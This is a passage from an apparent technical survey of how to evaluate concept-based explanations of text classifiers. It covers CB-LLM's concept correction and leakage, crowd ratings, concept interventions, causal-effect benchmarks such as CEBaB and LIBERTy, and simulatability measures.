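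The correction removes some genuine errors. An embedding model may place "The food was not delicious" close to "Delicious food", and setting that score to 0 is right. But the correction also treats every mixed review as an error. The mistakes this introduces depend on the label, which a good classifier's features are bound to reflect, so they are the systematic kind that *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* identified as harmful.

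The corrected scores also reveal the label. For every training text, all the scores above 0 belong to concepts from the true label's list, so in step 4 the network learns the label along with the concepts. The test is still fair because CB-LLM isn't given the labels of test texts, and ordinary classifiers also train on labels. But because the network learns the label, high accuracy is no evidence that the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. This conclusion follows from the formula, but Sun and colleagues don't draw it. They present the correction as a way to fix inaccurate scores.

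Their published examples fit this reading. One Yelp customer, trying sushi for the first time, liked the food and the helpful staff and found it reasonably priced. In the workshop version, the five concepts that contributed most to the "positive" label were friendly staff, a clean ambiance, amazing flavors, a great warranty and delicious food. In the later version, the top five were a responsive concierge, a quiet atmosphere, engaging podcasts, quick setup and clear signage.

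The two lists have nothing in common, and the second does not mention food. Yet the two versions have almost identical accuracy on Yelp, 0.9805 and 0.9806. If almost any concept from the positive list can support a positive label, the model can classify reviews accurately without identifying the right one. One review can't show how often this happens, but the later paper describes its examples as randomly selected.

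### What the crowd ratings measured

Sun and colleagues also used paid online workers for two tests of what they call faithfulness. In the first, workers saw a concept and the five texts that scored highest for it, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. Across four datasets, CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the rival 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews.

In the second test, workers compared two lists of five concepts offered as explanations for the same prediction. They preferred CB-LLM's list in 50.0% of cases (27.7% clearly, 22.3% slightly) and the rival's in 28.6% (14.8% clearly, 13.8% slightly). They rated the lists equally good in 21.4%.

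The rival in these tests may not have been the rebuilt TBM and C3M. The paper names it in its results, but the appendix describes a random baseline, which showed workers random texts in the first test and random concepts in the second. The appendix may repeat the description of the workshop study, which did use a random baseline. There, CB-LLM averaged 4.03 and random texts 3.15, and in a larger survey the averages were 3.92 and 3.08. If the 2.75 is the rebuilt rival's rating, workers rated concepts scored by a language model lower than earlier workers had rated random texts. That would be surprising, and would suggest that ratings from different surveys aren't comparable.

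The size of the survey is also unclear. According to the appendix, workers judged explanations for five texts per dataset, with three workers for each text, which makes at most 60 answers. Each answer would then be worth 1.7 percentage points, but two of the published percentages are only 1.0 point apart. Averaging separate percentages for each dataset could explain this, as could a larger survey than described.

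The main problem is that both tests largely measure plausibility, which a bigger survey would not fix. The first provides some evidence about f, because it shows that the highest scores for "Good breakfast options" go to reviews about breakfast. But it does not test the middling scores that most texts receive, or how the model uses them. In the second, workers chose the explanation that seemed more sensible to them, without any information about what the model would do if a concept changed.

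The correction is likely to help with such judgements whether or not it makes explanations more faithful. It discourages high scores for concepts from the wrong label's list, which look most out of place in an explanation. For the restaurant review, "Slow service" might look like a mistake in an explanation for "positive", although the reviewer mentioned it. In the workshop study, Sun and colleagues found that workers preferred explanations from the corrected version to those from the uncorrected one.

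Random concepts are also too weak a control if they are drawn from every label's list. In a sample screen from the survey, one explanation for a "negative" prediction includes "Excellent odor removal" and "Competitive interest rates". A stronger control would draw random concepts only from the predicted label's list. If workers liked those as much as the model's explanations, their preference would reflect agreement with the label rather than the content of the text.

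### Removing a concept from CB-LLM

Interventions give better evidence because they change the model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from the Yelp classifier because people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the label of 2,726 of the 38,000 test reviews from "negative" to "positive". A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them, or 79%, complained about prices. Removing "Unappetizing food" changed 370 labels, and 85% of those reviews complained about the food.

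The model clearly relied on the "Overpriced" score, and mostly in relevant reviews. But the 79% needs a comparison, because complaints about price may also be common in negative reviews whose label didn't change. It would be a modest result if 60% of those reviews complained about prices, and a strong one if 10% did. Researchers could also remove another negative concept with a similar weight, such as "Rude staff", and count how many of the reviews that change label complain about prices. If the share were again close to 79%, the "Overpriced" score would mostly measure negativity.

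The intervention must also have made the classifier less accurate. The model had previously mislabelled about 740 test reviews. Even if the intervention corrected all of them, about 1,990 of the 2,726 reviews whose predicted labels changed went from right to wrong. The net loss is between 3.3 and 7.2 percentage points, which is a lot for one concept out of 248. A restaurant chain might accept that loss to make its classifier ignore prices, but it should know about the loss before deciding.

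### Leakage

Leakage is information about the label that the concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. The simplest way to measure it compares the CBM's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the true concepts:

leakage = A(model) − A(true concepts)

A(true concepts) = Σ P(c) × max P(y | c)

The sum runs over every combination of concepts, c. For each one, the best possible guess is the most common label, y, among texts with that combination. Suppose people have checked 1,000 restaurant reviews for two concepts:

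| What the review contains | Reviews | Positive | Correct if guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food only | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Praise for the food and a complaint about service | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Neither | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| A complaint about service only | 300 | 10 | 290 |

A classifier that uses the true concepts can get at most 800 labels right, or 80%. If a CBM with the same two concepts reaches 88%, the extra 8 points come from other information in its concept scores. For example, the scores might be slightly higher whenever a customer promises to return. The explanation "praises the food: 0.95" would then partly reflect that promise, and readers couldn't tell this from the explanation.

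This estimate of leakage can be too low if f scores some reviews incorrectly. Scores without leakage might then allow only 76% accuracy, and the real leakage would be 12 points. The estimate can also be too high, because complaints vary in strength but the people who checked the reviews recorded only yes or no. A score that separates "a little slow" from "the worst service of my life" adds accuracy that counts as leakage, although strength is arguably part of what "complains about service" means. Collecting graded human ratings reduces this problem. With more concepts, the table becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and researchers have to train a model on the human ratings instead and measure its accuracy on new texts.

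### Random words and limits on the number of concepts

Another check requires no human ratings. Researchers replace the concepts with the same number of irrelevant or random words, such as "granite" and "saxophone", and retrain the CBM in the same way. If the real concepts give 93% accuracy and random words give 91%, the meaning of the concepts accounts for only 2 percentage points.

Random words can do this well because each concept's similarity score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the text's embedding. If an embedding has 768 numbers, the scores for 768 random words are normally enough to reconstruct it completely, just as 768 independent equations determine 768 unknowns. A linear model could then use the scores to predict any label it could predict from the embedding. The scores for 200 words lose some information but may well keep enough to predict a simple label such as "positive".

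CB-LLM would probably pass its accuracy tests with random words even more easily. If researchers assigned half of the words to "positive" and half to "negative", the correction would still set one half to 0 according to the true label, and the network would learn to reproduce that pattern. This prediction is based on the formula, and researchers could test it on SST2 in a few hours.

Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder for small leaks to add up. Suppose each meaningless score points to the right label 53% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 5 such scores is right 56% of the time, but a vote of 201 is right about 80% of the time. VLG-CBM (2024), a paper on an image model, introduced a measure for this purpose called the number of effective concepts, which counts the concepts with non-zero weights for each label. Comparing CBMs at the same number, such as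 five per label, prevents one from scoring higher just because it has more concepts.

AnyBottle provides some evidence that small bottlenecks can be accurate. Stammer and colleagues report that it is nearly as accurate as its black-box teacher while using about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that don't require concept labels. They also train the model to work with any number of concepts from the start of its list, so it can use fewer on easy texts. Six of their eight datasets contain images, and the two text datasets cover news topics and medical abstracts.

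A limit does not help if a single score contains the whole label. In CB-LLM's results with GPT-2, using fewer non-zero weights in the label layer lowered the uncorrected model's accuracy by 0.8 points on DBpedia and by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the other three datasets. With the correction, accuracy fell by 0.02 points on DBpedia and was identical to four decimal places on the other three. One likely reason is that each corrected score contains so much information about the label that the model can do without most of the others.

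Yes-or-no scores restrict leakage in another way, because they have no decimals in which to hide extra information. Ten yes-or-no features can describe a text in only 1,024 ways. Butler and colleagues' results give an idea of the cost:

| Dataset | Ten yes-or-no features | The same language model, asked directly | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 81.3% | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 41.0% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
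| HELOC (credit risk, written out as text) | 69.0% | 50.7% | 62.3% |

On news topics, the features lost 8.4 points and barely beat a linear model that used word counts. They did better than the direct prompt on credit risk, where the prompted model labelled 77% to 85% of applicants "at risk" whatever their records showed. Each test set had only 100 texts, so the lead of 2.3 points on emotions amounts to two or three texts. The yes-or-no answers can also leak a little information about the topic, since the model answering them sees the whole text and may answer "yes" to a feature because the article seems to be about sport.

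### Checking scores among texts with the same label

None of these checks shows directly whether a score varies with its concept. The score can be compared with human judgements, but the result can be misleading when the concept is closely tied to the label.

A concept score can look accurate even if it measures only the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of negative and positive reviews, and 80% of the negative ones and 20% of the positive ones complain about service. Suppose also that the "complains about service" score is 1 for every negative review and 0 for every positive one. A randomly chosen review with a complaint will then score higher than a randomly chosen one without a complaint 64% of the time, and the two will tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

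The solution is to make the comparison separately for each label. Among positive reviews, the useless score is always 0, so its result is exactly 0.50. A score that measures complaints would stay well above that. This check is particularly relevant to CB-LLM because its correction sets the score for "Slow service" to 0 in every positive training review. If the network learned this perfectly, its score could not pick out the positive reviews that mention slow service.

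### The case for tolerating leakage

Some leakage may be worth accepting. No list of concepts covers everything that matters in a text, and a strict bottleneck can't use anything missing from the list. In the example with two concepts, removing all leakage would lower accuracy by 8 points. A moderation team might reasonably accept leakage to catch more hate speech, as long as nobody relies on the concept scores for more than a rough idea of the reasons for a classification.

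Recent work also suggests that a score can be useful even if its name is imperfect. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names in their model as summaries of the evidence, not as definitions, and test whether the model relies on the scores. They remove the scores that most support a prediction, then remove the same number at random and compare the effects. If removing the supporting scores has a much larger effect, the model uses those scores, regardless of what they mean. Their model's accuracy was close to an ordinary classifier's on toxic comments, but it did worse on emotions, especially rare ones. They acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that each score represents a clean concept.

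This defence works for a developer who wants to know which part of the model to inspect or switch off, but not for someone who takes "complains about service: 0.90" at face value, such as a restaurant manager deciding whether to hire more waiters. Stammer and colleagues add that even a well-named concept may follow a spurious correlation. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

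Another option is to keep the extra information but make its contribution visible. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues combined their adjective scores with the ordinary embedding of the text, and performance rose by 1.8% on average. An explanation from such a model can show how much of a prediction came from the adjectives and how much from the embedding.

However, a model can rely on the unnamed part instead of the named concepts. The version of CB-LLM that generates text has unnamed scores beside the concept scores, and Sun and colleagues trained the unnamed scores to contain no information about the concepts. When they raised the score for a news topic such as "sport", the generated text matched that topic in 85% of cases, compared with 52% without this training. Anyone who adds an unnamed part to a classifier should therefore check that changing the named scores still changes the label.

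### Using a CBM as a reference method

Before comparing a new concept explanation with a CBM's, a researcher should check whether the CBM's explanations are good. For restaurant reviews, a reasonable start is to have people rate 400 test reviews for ten concepts, including 100 positive reviews with complaints and 100 negative ones with praise. The CBM's concept scores should match these ratings among reviews with the same label as well as overall.

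The CBM should also be clearly more accurate than a copy trained with the same number of random words in place of its concepts. If the CBM reaches 93% and the copy 92%, the CBM may still be a good classifier, but its concept names contribute little to its accuracy. Removing the concepts in an explanation should change the prediction much more than removing the same number of random concepts from the same label's list.

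Finally, the concepts shown to the reader should account for most of the prediction. An explanation usually lists the top five concepts. If they contribute 0.3 each to a total of 10, they account for only 15% of it, and the other 85% comes from concepts the reader doesn't see. Reporting this share takes no extra experiments.

CB-LLM with the correction is a useful reference for accuracy, but its concept scores should pass these tests before anyone treats them as a standard for explanations. The uncorrected version is safer in one respect, because its scores don't depend on the true labels. However, it can still leak information through the embeddings, and it labels 93.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 98.1% for the corrected version. A researcher with the budget to train both could report whether the new method's advantage holds against each.

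## Scoring concept explanations against measured causal effects

A concept explanation might rate the food as more important to a prediction than the service. To check this, a researcher can change only the description of the food in the text, run the explained model on both versions, and subtract the first output from the second. The researcher then does the same for the service and compares the two differences. Unlike the edits in a counterfactual explanation, these edits don't need to change the predicted label.

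### The effect of one concept

Suppose a customer writes "The pasta was delicious and the waiters were friendly", and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. With "tasteless" pasta the probability is 0.55, and with "rude" waiters it is 0.65. The effect of changing the food from good to bad is therefore −0.40, and the effect of changing the service is −0.30. Each of these is an individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

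ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x′ is the text after the concept changes from c to c′, and f gives the classifier's output. The average over N texts is the causal concept effect (CaCE), which serves as the reference answer for global explanations:

CaCE(c → c′) = (1/N) Σ ICaCE(xᵢ, c → c′)

Strictly, the ICaCE depends on what the same customer would have written about the same visit if the food had been worse and nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe that review, so an edited review has to take its place.

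Comparing existing reviews instead of editing them can give a very different estimate of a concept's effect. Suppose 80% of reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 30% of those that complain about the food. If good food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.40 and good service raises it by 0.30, the average probabilities for the two groups will differ by 0.40 + (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.30 = 0.55, of which 0.15 comes from the service.

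### Error distance and order-faithfulness

An explanation can be wrong about how large the effects are or about which effect is larger. The table compares two explanations of the pasta review.

| | Food | Service | Mean error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | −0.40 | −0.30 | | |
| Explanation A | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | Right |
| Explanation B | −0.33 | −0.37 | 0.07 | Wrong |

Explanation B is much closer to the measured effects, but a manager who used it to decide what matters most to the classifier would wrongly choose the service. Explanation A understates both effects by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly.

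Error distance is the average distance between the measured effects and the stated ones. Most classifiers output a probability for every label, so each effect is a list of changes in probability. Researchers use three distances to compare these lists. Cosine distance compares only their direction, the difference in norms compares only their size, and Euclidean (L2) distance depends on both. Toker and colleagues report the mean of all three in LIBERTy. For the food in the pasta review, the measured effect on "positive" and "negative" is (−0.40, +0.40), and explanation A gives (−0.20, +0.20). The cosine distance is 0 and the other two are each 0.28, so the mean is 0.19. An error of 0.34 in LIBERTy therefore does not mean that probabilities were off by 34 percentage points.

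Order-faithfulness comes from Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, who proposed it as a condition that every faithful method must meet. A method should rank one concept change above another only if its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned the condition into a score for individual texts:

order-faithfulness = share of comparisons in which sign(ICaCE₁ − ICaCE₂) = sign(E₁ − E₂)

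E₁ and E₂ are the effects the explanation gives for two changes to the same text, and they are compared separately for each label. This score also works for methods whose numbers have no natural scale. However, it penalizes all reversals equally. Reversing the order of −0.40 and −0.39 counts as much as reversing −0.40 and −0.01, although the first mistake hardly matters.

### CEBaB

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large collection of human-edited texts for this purpose. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid online workers to edit them. Each edit had a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any mention of the noise, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts covering four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Five other workers then labelled each text,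 and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

Workers also rated each review from one to five stars, so the effects on human ratings can be compared with the effects on a classifier's predictions. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average and the rating predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.42. For food, the effects were almost the same, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explanation of the classifier should report the 1.42-star effect of service, even though people would consider it exaggerated.

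Abraham and colleagues used the edits to compare several established methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food, matching finds another customer's review with bad food and the same labels for the other concepts, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Most of the methods did not beat this baseline. On the BERT classifier, only one other method tied with it on cosine distance.

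The methods were given unequal information, which helps explain the result. Matching used predicted labels for all four concepts and was given the specific change to explain. Three of the methods it beat, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, were not given the direction of the change, such as whether the food got better or worse. Their poor scores show that they are unsuitable for predicting a specific change, but not that they would be useless with the same information.

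### Learning from edited reviews

A causal proxy model is a copy of the explained model that learns to predict the effects of edits. Wu and colleagues built two versions and trained both to reproduce the original classifier's outputs on ordinary reviews. In the first, the copy receives the pasta review with an added marker that means "the food becomes negative". It learns to output 0.55, the original classifier's output for the edited review.

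The second version reserves a block of the copy's internal numbers for each concept. To simulate bad food, the researchers replace the food block with the one from any review that complains about food, and again train the copy to output 0.55. The copy can learn about the change only through that block, so it has to store information about food there. This version did slightly better than the marker version when the training pairs came from existing reviews, and slightly worse with human edits. Both versions need separate training for every classifier, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage.

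Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to write the edited review, an approach that needs no training. Its success depended on the examples in the prompt. For an LSTM classifier, its L2 error was 0.76 when the examples were pairs of existing reviews and 0.49 when they were pairs that people had edited, compared with 0.54 for the proxy model with reserved blocks.

Gat and colleagues extended this approach by telling the language model which concept to change and which related concepts to keep fixed. For example, if restaurants with better food also tend to have better service, an edit that measures the effect of food must leave service unchanged. They also trained an encoder for matching, using edits that ChatGPT wrote for the training texts. The encoder learned to place each text close to its edits and to suitable matches, and far from texts with the wrong concepts. After training, matching needs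 no further edits and can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating them.

They tested the methods on CEBaB with 24 kinds of concept change and five classifiers. Generated edits explained the classifiers best, and the trained encoder was the best matching method. Averaging over several edits or matches improved every method. The ranking was similar on a new dataset about people's stances on topics such as abortion. But GPT-4 had written the reference edits for that dataset, so the comparison was again biased towards edits generated by language models.

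Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank effects correctly on average, but only if the classifier's average output on the approximate texts equals its average output on the true counterfactuals. Tests are needed to establish whether a language model's edits meet this condition. By contrast, for any method that uses only observed data, they show how a hidden common cause could reverse the order of two effects without changing the explanation.

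### LIBERTy's causal models

Toker and colleagues wanted reference answers that don't depend on how people edit texts. Their benchmark, LIBERTy (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026), uses texts generated from a structural causal model. This model is a set of equations, each of which computes one concept's value from a random number and the concepts that influence it.

In the data on job applicants, for example, education depends on gender, race, age and a random number. If these add up to 1.4 for a woman, the equation rounds the total to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male adds 0.4, and the new total of 1.8 rounds to 2, a master's degree. The researchers need to know the equations exactly so that they can work out everything that follows from a change, but the equations don't have to describe real applicants.

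GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, a persona with details such as hobbies, and a template based on the structure of real texts or interviews. To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep the random numbers, persona and template fixed, change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o always outputs the most likely next token, so the rewriting adds no new randomness.

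There are three datasets, with texts of 311 to 351 words on average:

- **Workplace violence:** interviews with nurses, from which the classifier predicts whether they will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
- **Disease:** posts from a medical forum, with migraine, sinusitis and influenza as the labels.
- **Job applications:** personal statements that the classifier rates on a three-point scale.

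Three of the explained models, DeBERTa v3, T5 and Qwen 2.5, were small enough to fine-tune on 1,500 texts per dataset. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were prompted without fine-tuning.

### Eight methods compared

Five of the eight methods use matching. For each change, they search a set of existing texts for the three that have the new concept value and are otherwise most similar to the original, then average over them. They differ in how they measure similarity. One compares general-purpose sentence embeddings, another compares embeddings from an ordinary DeBERTa, and a third compares embeddings from a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the label. The remaining two first predict the concepts in each text. Approx then requires all the other concepts to match, or all but one if necessary, while ConVecs compares the predicted probabilities of all the concepts.

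For generated edits, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the original text. The prompt lists the concepts that must stay the same and those that may change as a consequence.

The other two methods need access to the classifier's activations. LEACE, a form of concept erasure, removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing them as little as possible. The explanation is the resulting change in the output. LEACE can only remove concepts, so Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data, where a symptom can be absent.

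The last method combines TCAV with ConceptSHAP. TCAV collects the model's activations for texts with and without a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the model's performance among these directions. The combined method gives only global explanations.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
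|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, ordinary DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generated edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV | – | – | 0.41 |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder came first on all three measures. The global column shows how often a method correctly ranked two concepts by overall importance, regardless of whether they raised or lowered a probability.

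The two methods that use activations may deserve higher rankings. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to the classifier's performance, not how much the output changes when the concept changes. For LEACE, Toker and colleagues describe using the network's final layer to calculate what to erase, but applying the erasure at the first layer, the embedding layer. If the code does this, the erased directions may have had little to do with the concept.

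### Why generated edits fell behind

Generated edits were the best method on CEBaB, but almost every other local method beat them on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well language models imitate human edits, which CEBaB used as its reference. LIBERTy's reference comes instead from a causal model that Gemini has not seen. Matched texts come from that same causal model, so they reflect its relationships.

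The GPT-3 result supports part of this explanation. The generator and the human reference edits stayed the same, but the error fell by about a third when the prompt contained human edits to imitate.

The disease data fit this explanation less well. Five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other symptom, so removing "weakness", for example, should change nothing else. A careful edit ought to do well here, but generated edits had their worst results on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36. A failure to anticipate further changes can't be the main reason for those results.

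Differences in wording may matter more, because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch instead of editing the original. In one published pair, the only intended change is that a patient no longer feels weak, but the second version also adds a sentence about helping patients develop coping skills and describes birdwatching differently. The measured effect includes the classifier's response to all of these changes.

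Llama's results on the nurse interviews suggest that this response can be large. The total change in its output averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 for each of the seven concepts. A classifier that reacted to the concepts would probably react more to some than to others, so much of the change may come from rewording. The matching methods had order scores of only 0.50 to 0.56 there, perhaps because there was little real order to find. Researchers could measure the effect of rewording by having GPT-4o rewrite texts with all the concept values unchanged, for instance by listing the values in a different order in the prompt, and recording how much the classifier's output changes.

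Matching also had two practical advantages. GPT-4o wrote both its texts and those used to train the fine-tuned classifiers, whereas Gemini's edits mixed two writing styles. Each matching estimate also averaged results from three texts, while the generation approach apparently used a single edit, although Gat and colleagues had found that averaging helps both approaches.

The choice of prompt made less difference. Toker and colleagues call their prompt the best of the four they tried, but another did better in their own results, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 instead of 0.54. Even with that prompt, generated edits would still do worse than most forms of matching.

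Finally, LIBERTy measures the total effect of a change, including its consequences for other concepts. In the job applicant example, the reference compares a woman with a bachelor's degree to a man with a master's. An employer who wants to know whether the classifier discriminates would compare two applicants with the same degree. An edit that changes only the gender is right for that question, but LIBERTy would count its difference from the reference as an error.

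### What a random ranking would score

Abraham and colleagues included a random control in CEBaB that used the difference between two random sets of probabilities as the predicted effect. The LIBERTy results have no such control, but an explanation that ranks two changes at random will be right half the time, so its expected order score is 0.50.

Generated edits scored 0.49, no better on average than random rankings. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.74, meaning it was right about three times out of four, roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

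The scores for generated edits vary widely, though. They were between 0.64 and 0.71 for the three fine-tuned classifiers on the nurse interviews, but only 0.10 for Llama on the disease data. A score of 0.10 is too low to come from random guessing, so either the estimated effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, or many were exactly equal and the formula counted these ties as errors. If 20% of comparisons were ties, guessing on the rest would give 0.40. Without Llama, the average for generated edits rises to 0.54.

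Global scores are less precise because they depend on few comparisons. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, and the score of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a single score of 0.71 would not be surprising for a random ranking. ConceptSHAP averaged 0.41 across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, which is enough to say that it showed no sign of ranking concepts correctly.

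### Whether the best method resembles the explained model

The best matching method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same labels as the explained classifiers, one of which is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The encoder may therefore represent two texts as similar based on the same features that classifier uses. The table compares the method's error with that of ConVecs, which matches texts by their predicted concepts.

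| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | ConVecs |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa v3 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both methods do worse towards the bottom of the table, so some classifiers are harder to explain. But fine-tuned matching's lead over the other method also shrinks, from 0.18 on DeBERTa to 0.04 on GPT-4o, as we would expect if resemblance helped.

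Shared architecture may be only part of the reason. T5 and Qwen also learned the task from labelled texts, and the encoder's lead is larger on them than on GPT-4o. Researchers could separate the two causes by using a fine-tuned T5 as the encoder. If the error were then lowest for the T5 classifier, that would be evidence that architecture matters.

Using a similar encoder is fair, since anyone explaining a fine-tuned DeBERTa could do the same. But the average of 0.34 is too optimistic for someone with a prompted model, for whom 0.41 and 0.48 are more relevant. The best method can also change. For GPT-4o on job applications, generated edits had the lowest error, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching. They also had the worst order score, at 0.60, so whether they rank first or last depends on the measure.

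### What synthetic text costs

Toker and colleagues argue that the causal models don't need to resemble the world, because an explanation only has to describe the classifier. This is a good defence of the reference answers, since a classifier's reaction to an artificial text is still a fact about that classifier. However, the methods might rank differently on texts that people write.

One reason for doubt is that the generated texts are unusually explicit about their concepts. A typical applicant introduces herself as "a 51-year-old Asian female with a Doctorate degree". Models trained to detect the concepts were right 90% to 96% of the time, which helps the two matching methods that depend on them. A restaurant customer might write only "we had to ask for the bill three times", and misjudging whether this is a complaint about service would lead to a worse match.

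The texts also don't always contain the concept values that GPT-4o was told to include. Thirteen annotators rated the texts highly for fluency and coherence, and they found every value in the disease data but only 84.7% in the job applications. If a statement leaves out the applicant's volunteering, the measured effect of changing that value may reflect little except rewording.

Synthetic pairs are still useful for studying the classifiers themselves. Toker and colleagues found that the prompted models were less sensitive to demographic concepts and suggest that safety training may be the reason. Changing a job applicant's gender shifted GPT-4o's ratings by a total of 0.21 across the labels, compared with 0.68 for education. But changing race shifted its predictions about nurses by 0.72, more than for any other model, so the pattern is not general.

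A new method should therefore be tested on both benchmarks. CEBaB uses human-written texts but relies on people's edits, while LIBERTy controls the concepts exactly but uses artificial texts. A method that does well on only one may be exploiting how that benchmark's reference answers were made.

### The missing concept bottleneck model

None of the eight methods is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), so beating all of them doesn't show that a new method beats CBMs. The results aren't evidence against CBMs either.

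The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' test of the S-Learner on CEBaB. The S-Learner predicts a review's concepts, then uses them to imitate the classifier's output. With BERT as the explained model, its L2 error of 0.74 matched the best earlier result, but it did worse on cosine distance (0.63 versus 0.59) and on the difference in norms (0.54 versus 0.44). Because these results measure how well a bottleneck imitates another classifier, they don't show how well a CBM explains itself.

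LIBERTy's pairs would make that second test straightforward. Researchers could train a CBM on the texts and their known concept values, then estimate the effect of each change by altering the concept score by hand. The reference would be the change in the CBM's output when it is given the counterfactual text. If one concept influences others, researchers would have to alter all the affected scores, because the reference measures the total effect.

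In the earlier restaurant example, setting "praises the food" to 0 by hand lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.17, so the predicted effect is −0.73. Suppose the CBM's probability were 0.27 for a version of the review without the praise, because its complaint score also fell. The measured effect would then be −0.63, and the explanation's error would be 0.10.

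## Testing whether explanations help people or models predict the classifier

Many explanations don't state how large an effect is, so researchers can't measure their error. But anyone who believes the explanation "The review is positive because the customer's praise for the food outweighs the slow service" should expect a different label if the customer had disliked the food. Researchers can show the explanation to an observer, ask how the classifier will label other reviews, and run the classifier to check. A classifier is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs.

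The observer who predicts the classifier's output can be a person or another model. Each prediction is checked against the classifier's actual output, so the same test works for attributions, counterfactuals, concepts and free-text explanations.

### The gain from an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions of this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a forward test, observers study some reviews with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predict its labels for new reviews. In a counterfactual test, they see one review with the classifier's label and explanation, then predict the classifier's label for an edited version.

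Suppose the observer knows that the classifier gives "The food was excellent but the service was slow" a 0.90 probability of "positive", and that "excellent" contributed +0.50. The edited review replaces "excellent" with "average". The observer subtracts 0.50 from 0.90, gets 0.40, and predicts "negative". The prediction is correct, because the classifier gives the edited review a 0.30 probability of "positive".

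Many people would have guessed "negative" anyway, because the edited review no longer contains any praise. Accuracy with the explanation therefore means little until the same kind of observer has also tried without it. The difference is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted the counterfactual test to language models but measured observers' accuracy only with explanations, so its results don't show whether the explanations helped. Predicting 79% of labels correctly with explanations is an improvement only if observers predict fewer correctly without them, such as 70%.

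A gain of 9 percentage points is also harder to achieve from 90% than from 70%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An increase from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30. A value of 1 means that observers made no errors with the explanations, and a negative value means that the explanations made observers less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when observers are already very accurate. On 500 reviews, an increase from 0.95 to 0.96 is only five more correct predictions but gives a normalized gain of 0.20.

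### Explanations that give away the label

If observers predict the label of the review being explained, the explanation "I chose positive because the review is positive" will give them perfect accuracy, even though they learn nothing about how the classifier works.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a correction. It counts an explanation as leaking if an observer can work out the label from the explanation alone. The gain is calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and the two results are averaged with equal weight. The table shows an invented example with 500 reviews.

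| Explanations | Reviews | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 400 | 280 | 400 | +0.30 |
| Not leaking | 100 | 60 | 55 | −0.05 |
| All | 500 | 340 | 455 | +0.23 |

The plain gain is 0.23, but the adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125. Most of the apparent benefit came from explanations that gave away the answer, and the others made predictions slightly worse.

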